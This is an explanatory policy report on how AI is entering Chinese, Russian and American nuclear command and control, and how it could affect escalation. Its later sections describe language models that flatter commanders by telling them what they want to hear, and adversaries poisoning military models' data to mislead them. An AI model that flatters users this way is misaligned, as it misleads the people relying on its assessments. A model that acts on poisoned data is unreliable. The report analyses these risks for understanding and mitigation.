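# AI in Chinese and Russian military command and its possible effect on decisions in nuclear crises

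## How a nuclear decision is made and where AI could enter it

China, Russia and the United States are all bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into military command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which commanders learn what is happening, decide and give orders. Most of this software sorts reports, identifies objects in sensor data, predicts what an opponent may do or suggests a plan, and an officer then decides. Officers and scholars in both China and Russia have written about how far such help should go. The question matters most for nuclear weapons, because a leader may have only minutes to interpret a warning and cannot call back a missile after launch. A machine that fires by itself is one possible danger. A human leader might also decide differently because of what a machine has shown, and far more of today's software is relevant to that possibility.

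### Nuclear crises and stability

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) takes its definition of a nuclear crisis from a long-running research project on international crises. In such a crisis, a disruptive act makes two nuclear-armed states behave with more hostility towards each other and makes fighting more likely. The definition doesn't require a nuclear threat, so it covers the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam as well as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, the danger of a crisis depends on whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and on how far leaders control each step of escalation. At Doklam, first use offered little and leaders kept control. In the Cuban missile crisis, the danger was that leaders would lose control of events. The most dangerous crises combine strong reasons for first use with weak control, and the paper's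 example is a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea.

Crisis stability is what strategists call a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that waiting will disarm it. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to fire early, and AI could increase that doubt even if no state uses it in a command system. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if AI helps one state track another's mobile launchers and submerged submarines, the second state may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate.

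Control also depends on factors such as firm command institutions, red lines that both sides understand and working channels between leaders. It is weaker when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, bases, missiles or command links, a problem known as entanglement. An attack on a shared radar in a conventional war may look like the start of a nuclear one. Most of the American systems that carry nuclear orders also serve conventional missions, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

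### Authority and the systems that serve it

In the United States, only the President may order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command".

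Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, procedures and facilities through which US leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and pass on the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement, under which forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. A rule that reserves the decision to a human being settles who has authority, but not what AI may do inside these systems.

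### Kinds of AI

Some of the AI in question is old, including rule-based automation, which follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance and so always gives the same output for the same input. Early-warning systems, which use satellites and radars to detect a missile attack before the warheads arrive, rely on it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe rules that identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and pass the result to human operators for checking. Expert systems are related but more elaborate, and combine a store of specialist knowledge with rules for applying it. Decision-support systems, which sort information, forecast outcomes or propose options for a human who decides, have similar origins. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees.

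Developers train a machine-learning classifier on many labelled examples, such as radar tracks, and it then assigns a label to each new one, often with a probability. It can detect patterns that no programmer thought to write down. However, its developers may be unable to explain why it chose a particular label, and it can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. These weaknesses matter to nuclear planners, who have historically wanted systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

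Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and propose plans. Because they can respond to almost any request, staff could use them at nearly every stage of a decision, and nobody can test them on every input they might receive. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the objection that they are brittle more than the objection that they are opaque.

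### From detection to transmission

The United States has published more about how it would decide to use nuclear weapons than China or Russia has, so the American procedure is the usual guide to the steps involved.

The decision process begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket, within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. Software raises an alert once two independent sensor systems have detected the threat and the data cross a preset threshold. A classifier would fit naturally at this stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It used an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object was a missile. Other programs could compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known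 missiles, or monitor the sensors for signs of a fault. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

Officers must next assess whether the object is a threat. Software works out each missile's path, point of impact and time of arrival, while analysts compare the tracks with intelligence reports. At NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, a program called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors that used to sit in separate systems, according to Mishra and Reiner. An LLM could summarise intercepted messages and diplomatic reports, and a forecasting model could estimate the opponent's next move. There is less reason to trust software's assessment of intentions than its calculation of a missile's path. Engineers can test whether a program recognises a missile by running it on records of past launches, but judging whether a launch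 is a genuine threat depends, as Agahi stresses, on a political and military context that the software may lack. Models also have no past nuclear missile attacks to learn from.

A credible threat leads to a conference. During the Cold War, NORAD's commander convened the Missile Attack Conference, and the most senior participant decided whether the President had to join, according to the National Security Archive. Today the President would confer with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior officers, who would describe the attack and explain the possible responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI could shape this conversation through the displays and summaries the participants see. Shanahan worries that they may not know AI was involved, since an analyst far from the nuclear forces may have drafted part of an assessment with an LLM. He wants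 staff to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

Those options come from a book of prepared war plans, which the President's military aide reportedly carries in a satchel. If time allows, the President can ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, for a new plan. Command centres already have software that sets out options and their consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate, compare and reorder strike options continuously as intelligence changes. A leader with minutes to choose is unlikely to look beyond the list. Whoever controls which options the software lists, and in what order, therefore has a good deal of influence over the decision, even though the President formally makes it.

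Authorisation itself is quick. The President gives an identifying code from a personal card, and no second official has to agree. American policy keeps AI out of this step. In its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the President's decision, meaning that a system cannot take such an action until a person approves it. In the same statement, STRATCOM says it plans to use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decision-making.

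The Pentagon and STRATCOM then send the order to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Once a human has decided, software quickly composes the authenticated message. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay orders if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. AI could find routes for messages through a jammed or damaged network. The decision has already been made at this step, so the risk is that a fault or an intruder blocks or corrupts a real order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the President cannot cancel the order afterwards if the alarm proves false.

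Specialists disagree about how much of this has already happened. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that the work was under way, but they inferred this from STRATCOM's stated priorities and from agreements under which American weapons laboratories test commercial models, which is far from using them in a command post. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Yet the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, targeting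 and decision support. The accounts are compatible if AI is entering mostly through conventional intelligence and planning tools whose output nuclear commanders also use.

### Minutes or days

A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the conference and the launch all take up part of that time. A 1975 Project RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes between the President's decision and American Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude. Some analysts think the President would have less than ten minutes to listen, choose and give the order.

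The timetable applies only if a leader wants to retaliate after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. This practice is known as launch on warning. American officials call their version "launch under attack". Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it. Defenders reply that the option strengthens deterrence and doesn't oblige anyone to use it. American submarines would survive a first strike, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

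Other decisions would take days or weeks. A president might consider using nuclear weapons first during a conventional war, or delay responding to a limited strike. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, has proposed starting planning at early signs of trouble, to leave more time for discussion once a missile warning comes.

AI's role would depend on how long the decision takes. In ten minutes, a leader can absorb little beyond what sensors, classifiers and displays provide. Over ten days, staffs write hundreds of assessments and plans, and an LLM may have contributed to any of them. Mistakes could also be harder to correct in the longer case. A second sensor can expose a false missile track within minutes, but a wrong theory of the opponent's intentions can persist and influence every later report.

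### The Chinese and Russian postures

China has pledged since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. If the pledge holds, its leaders would only be deciding whether and how to retaliate, based on whether an attack has occurred, who launched it and which Chinese forces survive. Authority lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and above all with its chairman, Xi Jinping. For decades China kept a small force and planned to ride out an attack before responding, so survival mattered more than speed, but new warning satellites and radars could now let it respond sooner. Saltini and colleagues describe China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as much simpler than the American and Russian systems and free of Cold War equipment, so new technology can be added quickly.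 They base this on a 2019 survey, which is weak evidence of what the PLA has installed since.

Russia makes no such pledge. Its governing text, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), gives the decision to the President. One condition that permits nuclear use is the receipt of "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. A Russian president may therefore launch on warning but does not have to, and the decision depends heavily on what counts as reliable. The 2024 text also lowered the stated threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains.

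The Russian machinery does not quite match the legal position. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the President, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and that missile command posts need a code from at least two of the three. He also describes a warning system that raises the level of threat automatically. An operator can argue through a separate channel that a warning is mistaken, but the designers deliberately kept this role small. They reasoned that leading experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. (Perimeter, a separate Soviet-built system, exists to pass on a launch order if an attack has destroyed the leadership.)

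### Weighing the sources

The Chinese and Russian governments keep most of this secret, and writings on AI in their military command vary widely in authority. Official documents rank highest. The *Fundamentals*, issued by presidential order, bind every Russian government body involved in nuclear deterrence. White papers and signed agreements also commit a government publicly, though less tightly. Governments also use these texts to send messages to opponents. The *Fundamentals* list among their principles keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use, and Ryabikhin observes that no nuclear state within the Non-Proliferation Treaty has published its operational plans. Official texts are therefore good evidence of a government's declared position but weaker evidence of what its officers would do in a crisis.

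The *PLA Daily* and *Krasnaya Zvezda* are the newspapers of the Chinese and Russian armed forces, and their editors keep to the approved line. A signed column about future war shows mainly that the opinion is allowed, so it deserves less weight than an editorial or a report of a leader's speech.

Professional journals are more detailed than official policy documents but less binding. In *Military Thought*, which the Russian defence ministry publishes, officers dispute concepts, propose reforms and sometimes argue for programmes they want funded. Publication does not mean that the General Staff agrees or that anyone has ordered the equipment. Proposals are often not adopted. Ryabikhin mentions one to state in Russia's military doctrine that an attack on early-warning systems signals a coming nuclear strike, but the drafters left it out. The 2024 *Fundamentals* do, however, permit nuclear use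 after an attack on critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The proposal was not policy, but ignoring it would have meant missing a concern that official policy addresses in other words.

University scholars are further from command. They can be franker about risks, and those who meet foreign experts often write partly for them, but few can know what the armed forces have built. Foreign analysts translate this material and can compare it with budgets, contracts and satellite images, so they are indispensable sources on military programmes. But they choose which passages to translate, and many work for institutions that advise a rival government. An American report that repeats a claim from a Chinese journal article does not independently confirm it.

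## The Chinese case for AI in command

Chinese military writers usually have conventional war in mind when they argue for AI in command. They want a headquarters to understand a battle and act before its opponent does. A smaller group of Chinese experts applies similar reasoning to nuclear warning and retaliation. Both arguments are part of a programme the PLA calls intelligentization.

### Intelligentization and its targets

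Intelligentization is the PLA's term for the stage of military development built on AI. It follows mechanization, which supplies modern weapons in large numbers, and informatization, which links them through digital networks. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that once an army has many modern weapons that all produce data, it needs AI to manage the data, and AI can then also automate weapons and speed up decisions.

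In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) says the victory started a debate in the PLA about the future of command. Also in 2016, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission called for AI, big data and cloud computing in the command system for joint operations. Xi Jinping told the Party congress in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) points out that by 2020 the main textbook of the PLA's National Defense University treated intelligentized war as the dominant form of future conflict.

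The programme's first deadline is 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes a defence ministry spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, as saying that this goal requires the PLA to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together and seize the initiative in a worldwide military transformation. The next deadline is 2035, which *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes as an important milestone for modernising the armed forces, with intelligentization as a key pillar. Xi wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. This wording sets no measurable standard for command, so outsiders will find it hard to tell in 2027 whether headquarters have met their part of the goal.

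PLA writers also see AI as a chance to pass the United States. They call this "overtaking on a curve", because a slower car may get ahead at a bend.

### Why commanders would need machines

The argument starts with the volume of data. In a May article in the *PLA Daily* (2021), Li Shihua and two co-authors described a battlefield full of sensors, joined by networks that check each report against the others. They wrote that a commander who decides from experience alone already looks "dull and slow" when faced with so much fast-changing information. A March article in the *PLA Daily* (2021) describes programs that would sort sensor reports and openly published material, search them for patterns and predict a target's movements. Officers would combine the results with their own judgement.

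The next step in the argument is about speed. PLA writers have adopted the American OODA model, which treats decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop first leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Li Shihua and co-authors write that the loop shrank from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. They add that drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

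The series gives no source for these figures, and the last example concerns a drone attacking something it has just found. Deciding how to conduct a war, or whether to escalate one, is a different task, and nothing in the series suggests that it has become hundreds of times faster. The figures do support the more modest point that a staff taking hours to approve a strike on a moving target will usually lose the target.

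AI is supposed to shorten every part of the loop. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts expect faster and more accurate data processing, a better picture of the battlefield, shorter decision times and rehearsal through simulation. Major General Zeng Haiqing, quoted by Wang and colleagues, believes that intelligent combat systems can "see, understand, learn, and think". Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, describe how this might work in a headquarters. Commanders would issue a running list of targets instead of choosing in advance which unit strikes which target. A decision-support system would then compare what each available weapon could do and assign the strikes.

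Of the proposed uses of AI, rehearsal reaches furthest up the chain of command. Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping, writing in the same issue of the *PLA Daily* as Li Shihua, wanted to bring AI into the war games that China uses to study major strategic choices. The software would play a capable enemy, run the game repeatedly under different conditions and pick out the factors that changed the result. They called it an "external brain" for strategic decision-makers. They did not mention nuclear weapons, but they wanted the games to include the background to a crisis and the choices of several governments. A leader who had rehearsed a crisis this way might apply the lessons in a real one.

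PLA writers therefore conclude that command should become a partnership between officers and AI. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports that they expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with each side making up for what the other lacks. General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, predicted that a combination of human and machine would be the highest form of intelligence. Others go further and hope that such collaboration will "realize human self-transcendence", as quoted in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* by CSBA, a Washington think tank.

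A PLA officer can doubt that a machine has good judgement and still want its help. The case for AI in command requires only the belief that a commander with too many reports to read and an enemy already using AI will decide better with AI than without it.

### The command brain

Officers using separate programs to sort images or plan routes would still have to combine the results themselves. Some PLA researchers imagine a "command brain" or "battle brain" that would do much of this work, using information from the whole battlefield to help direct forces. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) finds that these researchers see AI-enabled command and control as the next development after today's unmanned weapons. They consider it central to intelligentized war but still distant. Obstacles include political risk, bias, unreliable software, and shortages of trustworthy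 data and skilled people.

Simulation would help with the shortage of data. According to Nouwens, better simulators would train officers who have never fought and also produce data for training the future command brain. However, a system trained on simulated wars learns the simulation designers' assumptions about how wars go.

People also use "brain" for much less ambitious software. Lan Yushi is chief scientist at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company that has built command systems for decades. In an interview that Kania cites, Lan described command information systems in general as a smart "brain" that multiplies the effectiveness of forces. Defense One (2025) applies the phrase "decision-making brain" to Tianji, a cloud-based product for planning and intelligence analysis from the Chinese firm U-Tenet. A Chinese reference to a command brain may therefore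 mean either a future system for running a campaign or planning software already on sale.

### Inexperienced officers and a suspicious Party

China last fought a major war in 1979, and its leaders have openly doubted the quality of their commanders. Since 2015 Xi and senior officers have complained that some commanders suffer from the "five incapables": they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Software that interprets a battle and proposes a plan would help with several of these tasks.

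The PLA has also tried to train better officers, with more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces. Kania thinks outsiders should not dismiss the progress of the past decade, although PLA commentaries still describe the problem as not fully solved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may use more advanced AI to compensate for weak commanders. They present this as something to watch for, not as an existing plan.

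Some PLA authors, however, think the value of AI depends on the skill of its users. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that intelligentized operations will succeed only if users ask suitable questions and understand the limits of AI. If so, AI is a poor remedy for the five incapables, because an officer who cannot judge a situation will have trouble noticing errors in the software's assessment of it.

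Concern about officers' loyalty may be another motive. In explaining the removal of senior officers, officials have cited corruption and threats to the Party's absolute control of the PLA. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists at high rank, especially in the services with the most important strategic missions, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. This is a foreign analyst's inference, and PLA authors would have little freedom to publish such an argument.

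Some indirect evidence fits this. CSBA concludes that intelligentization aims at highly centralised decision-making, which would give the top leadership more direct control. But the PLA also encourages frontline commanders to use what it calls "subjective initiative", according to Kania, and it seems to be training for both approaches. Wang and colleagues also found no PLA article on how to make military AI politically reliable, and they suspect that PLA writers may simply assume it will be.

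### From journal articles to generative AI

The broadest recent survey of this literature is a March 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They reviewed more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, using 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Papers on command covered fire planning, force deployment, air combat and missions that combine several services. Some researchers wanted software to adjust its recommendations to the user's stage in the OODA loop or to the amount of uncertainty. The *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on AI and the kill chain.

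The study found PLA media reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up the OODA loop, with no concrete applications or published results. The researchers judged that existing systems were good at finding and classifying targets but, as of late 2025, lacked the understanding of cause and effect that many tactical decisions require. AI has improved quickly since then, so this limit may not last.

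PLA authors discussed poor data, badly trained users and enemy deception, but wrote little about escalation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA authors may not be interested in it, may discuss it only in secret journals or may leave it to civilian experts. The choice of journals is probably another reason, because most of the 16 are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Applications*, and few people would submit an essay on nuclear crises to them.

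With generative AI, the case for AI in command now covers writing up information as well as sorting it. After the release of ChatGPT, Hu Xiaofeng, a leading war-gaming expert at the National Defense University, expected such models to help with data analysis and decision support. In 2024, PLA researchers proposed that future command systems might use several LLM agents, programs that divide a task among themselves. According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report published by the security company Recorded Future, the PLA wants generative AI to make intelligence work faster, more accurate and cheaper, and the tools can reportedly analyse data, write intelligence products, answer questions and recommend actions.

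Articles from 2026 continue in this direction. Yuan cites one by Deng Xiaolin and colleagues in the magazine *Military Digest* on how generative AI could strengthen forces in future wars. According to Yuan's summary, such models would proactively produce information for decisions and keep the picture of a changing battlefield up to date.

More technical papers deal with particular staff jobs. In *作战方案智能推荐方法综述* (2026) ("A review of methods for intelligently recommending operational plans"), Jiao, Luo and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology compare traditional ways of choosing a plan with AI methods, including ones that search through possible plans. *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* (2026) ("Designing LLM applications for a command-and-control data platform") argues that existing data platforms do little to make decisions more efficient. It proposes a specialised LLM, working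 with other models, that would let commanders make decisions from fragmented data. *基于大模型技术的可视化作战实验系统构建* (2026) ("Building a visual combat-experiment system with large models") describes a rehearsal system that uses language models, image models and multiple agents to simulate combat.

Between them, these papers propose that LLMs help read reports, compare plans and test them. They present methods and designs, not systems in use, but the PLA has asked industry for related technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

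### The narrower nuclear argument

*Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania, 2019) was one of the first accounts of how AI might enter China's NC3. Early warning was a Chinese weakness at the time, and Chinese strategists worried about a "false negative", a real attack that their sensors failed to detect. With a small arsenal and a no-first-use pledge, China could lose many of its missiles before its leaders knew a war had begun. China was also building parts of its NC3 for the first time, and Kania thought this might make the PLA more willing to use new technology to compensate for its weaknesses.

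The account was mainly a forecast. CETC had displayed new warning radars and satellite-based systems at a 2018 air show and advertised that they could merge data from many sources, but it released few technical details. Kania knew of no nuclear unit connected to the PLA's main integrated command platform.

Chinese experts have since made the argument more specific. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, from 2025, traces its main steps to a 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence*. Early warning requires a lot of labour and produces a lot of data, and the volume of information about an enemy's actions may prevent commanders from deciding quickly. AI could screen the data, improve their quality and distinguish false warnings from real ones, which would leave leaders more time. Generative AI could then suggest responses to nuclear and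 non-nuclear threats.

The need would grow if China adopted launch on warning. The US Defense Department believes China's new sensors are meant to provide that option. A leader who launched on warning would have to trust the sensors, because the decision would come before any explosions could confirm the attack.

In any warning system, a low threshold for raising the alarm catches more real attacks but causes more false alarms, while a high threshold does the opposite. A more accurate classifier can reduce missed attacks and false alarms at once, which is the best technical reason for putting AI into early warning. Someone must still choose the threshold, and a government that chiefly fears missing an attack has a reason to set it low, giving up some of the classifier's protection against false alarms. Other Chinese experts doubt that enough good data exist to train such a classifier.

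It is often hard to tell whether a Chinese author is recommending these uses of AI. Su and Yuan translate a passage that lists three: analysing nuclear intelligence and supporting decisions, improving nuclear command systems, and building missile launchers with more autonomy. The first would include identifying a nuclear attack faster and predicting where an enemy may deploy its weapons. Yuan later gives a very similar list, but presents it as what Chinese analysts see other nuclear powers doing. Chinese authors also draw on Western research, and two PLA analysts whom Su and Yuan quote were following a 2019 article by the scholar James Johnson. Such a list in a Chinese journal is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA plans to build.

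### What remains for humans to decide

Chinese writers and officials generally say people should stay in charge. Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping want humans to lead the assessment of AI-assisted war games. Liu Kui points out that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so commanders need clear rules about who is accountable. Government position papers from 2021 and 2022 call for AI to remain under human control, and in November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

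Chinese writers are vaguer about the work that comes before a decision. Iida describes PLA writers who expect AI to take command and make decisions alongside officers, with no clear division between the two. In Gao and Chen's plan for assigning strikes, the software closes the kill chain "autonomously", and the passage that Wang and colleagues translate doesn't mention an officer approving each attack. A Chinese working paper from July 2022 accepts weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" if they are always under human control. Kania found PLA thinking on the subject more pragmatic than the American and NATO debate, and more concerned with gaining an advantage in battle than with traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

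China Brief points out that the 2024 agreement leaves a similar gap in nuclear command. Chinese leaders could reserve the launch order for themselves and still let software discard a warning as false before any of them saw it.

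## Chinese warnings that AI will make crises harder to control

Many of the Chinese experts who worry about AI are employed by the same military universities and defence companies as those who want more of it. They too expect AI to help a headquarters find targets and plan strikes. But they think that once both sides rely on it, leaders may be unable to slow down or end a confrontation, and that a conventional clash could then turn nuclear.

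### Two reviews of Chinese journals

Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on how AI will affect future warfare. Most of the authors belonged to the PLA or China's defence industry. In almost all the articles that discussed escalation, the writers concluded that AI would make it harder to control. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology and scholars from the PLA Air Force, for example, expected the outbreak and escalation of crises to become more uncertain. Bresnick does not say how many articles discussed escalation, so the near-unanimity may rest on far fewer than 50.

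An earlier study from CSET, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, covered 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These experts were optimistic about using machine learning to track and strike targets, but they also believed that AI would undermine strategic stability, including between China and the United States. They most often argued that it could cause miscalculation or escalation, or weaken a state's ability to retaliate. (The second argument includes fears that American surveillance, drones or cyberattacks could disarm China.)

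Bresnick also works at CSET, and both reviews relied on published Chinese journals, so the reviews are not fully independent. The earlier review shows that Chinese experts were worried before ChatGPT existed. Their concern began with sensors, autonomous weapons and cyberattack, and language models have added to it.

The earlier study also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their view to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans feared a Soviet lead in missiles. Their overestimates make the experts less reliable about what American systems can do, but make their warning about miscalculation more believable, because a government that overrates its opponent's AI may react in a crisis to a capability that doesn't exist.

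### How leaders could lose control

The most common worry in Bresnick's review is speed. Leaders manage a crisis partly by pausing to find out what happened, confer, send a message and wait for an answer. If forces on both sides can find and strike targets within minutes, several exchanges could take place before either government understands the first. PLA writers who want a faster decision loop usually assume a slower opponent. When both sides are fast, neither gains much time to think, and the delays that used to give diplomacy a chance disappear.

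Commanders in fast-moving operations also have a reason to delegate by approving whole categories of action in advance, because approving each action separately causes delays. Some experts in Bresnick's review warn that autonomous weapons could then push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

Commanders might also give up authority without deciding to. Writing in the *PLA Daily* in December 2026, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan describe how officers gradually come to depend on software that quickly produces plans that look almost perfect. Some officers may even leave life-and-death decisions to the machine. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Sun and Li also warn that units that find and attack targets on their own might break the rules of engagement, or even cross the political limits set for the war, in pursuing the greatest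 damage. Such units could cross those limits by striking a radar that also serves an opponent's nuclear forces.

Sun and Li want the human to be the last and most important "gate" in planning. They say an officer should step in at once and take back control if the software's orders conflict with the design of the operation. This is sensible, but an officer needs time to understand an order well enough to reject it, and the software's main attraction is that it saves time.

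Opaque software is another concern because its developers cannot predict all the conditions in which it will fail. Chinese experts quoted by Bresnick fear that "unexpected behavior" could cause accidents, make NC3 less reliable and raise the risk of accidental nuclear conflict. Such a failure is more likely in a crisis, because forces then move and communicate in ways that peacetime data may not include.

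More testing would reduce this risk, but some of the experts expect competition to cut testing short. A government that fears its rival will deploy a system first may deploy its own before it is ready, even if it understands the danger. Chinese experts also add to the pressure they warn about. CSET found that they frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up their own research.

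Yuan warns that AI would make an opponent's actions harder to interpret even if every system worked as designed. When an opponent moves a missile brigade or switches on a radar, a government tries to work out why, using what it knows of the opponent's commanders, doctrine and past behaviour. This knowledge is less useful if software recommended the action, because neither side can accurately judge the basis of the other's AI-assisted decisions or predict what the other will do next. Yuan expects the added uncertainty to reduce crisis stability. Better methods for explaining AI might help each side understand its own software, but no armed force is likely to show an adversary how its command system produces recommendations.

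### False information and missing data

Zhang Gaosheng is a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the foreign ministry. In an April 2025 article for *The Paper*, a Shanghai news site, he identified several ways in which AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. According to China Brief, the concern is that the more deeply AI enters critical nuclear infrastructure, the more room there is for miscalculation, technical weaknesses and unintended escalation. On this view, much of the danger arises before anyone considers a launch, for instance from a mistaken warning.

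An opponent might cause that mistake deliberately. A July 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, summarised in China Brief, discussed poisoning a model's data. An adversary who knows how a model weighs different kinds of information can hide some activities and expose others to lead it to the wrong conclusion. Armies have long tried to deceive enemy analysts in this way, but deceiving software could have wider effects because many headquarters may use the same model, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

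Deepfakes, realistic videos or recordings made with AI, could mislead human analysts as well. In October 2021 an article in the journal *Information Security and Communications Privacy* described how someone might fake a recording of senior civilian or military leaders and leak it to another country's intelligence service. China Brief reports a related fear that AI and cyber tools could let terrorists or other third parties turn nuclear-armed states against each other. Once deepfakes are common, leaders may also doubt a genuine message meant to calm them.

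Data would be scarce even if it were honestly reported. One Chinese observer cited by China Brief expects nuclear models to be unreliable because there are few relevant examples and developers have limited access to them. Secrecy therefore worsens the shortage. Developers could generate artificial examples, but FPRI (2025), an American think tank, says China's AI-driven simulations lack the unpredictability and chaos of real combat.

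These problems are harder to notice when software presents its results clearly. An officer who receives two contradictory reports knows that something is wrong, but may not see the contradiction if a program has already merged them into one map. A *PLA Daily* article from November 2026 argues more generally that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command in a less visible form. Sun and Li warn that a constantly updated picture can persuade commanders that they have a "God's-eye view", which may lead them to underestimate the enemy.

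### Models that agree with the commander

On 9 June 2026 the *PLA Daily* published an article about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Liu Zhen reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" to an armed force that increasingly relies on automated systems, and far more dangerous in military work than in daily life.

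Language models tend to agree with users partly because of how developers train them. In a common method, people score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scores well. People often give higher scores to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. CCTV News' *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* (2026) ("How can we stop AI models from just agreeing with you?") explained this to Chinese viewers the day before the *PLA Daily* article appeared. Tian Tian, an AI safety specialist interviewed for the report, said that today's models almost never get a plain fact wrong, such as whether the Sun or the Moon is closer to Earth, but that they are more likely to follow the user's preferences on ambiguous questions.

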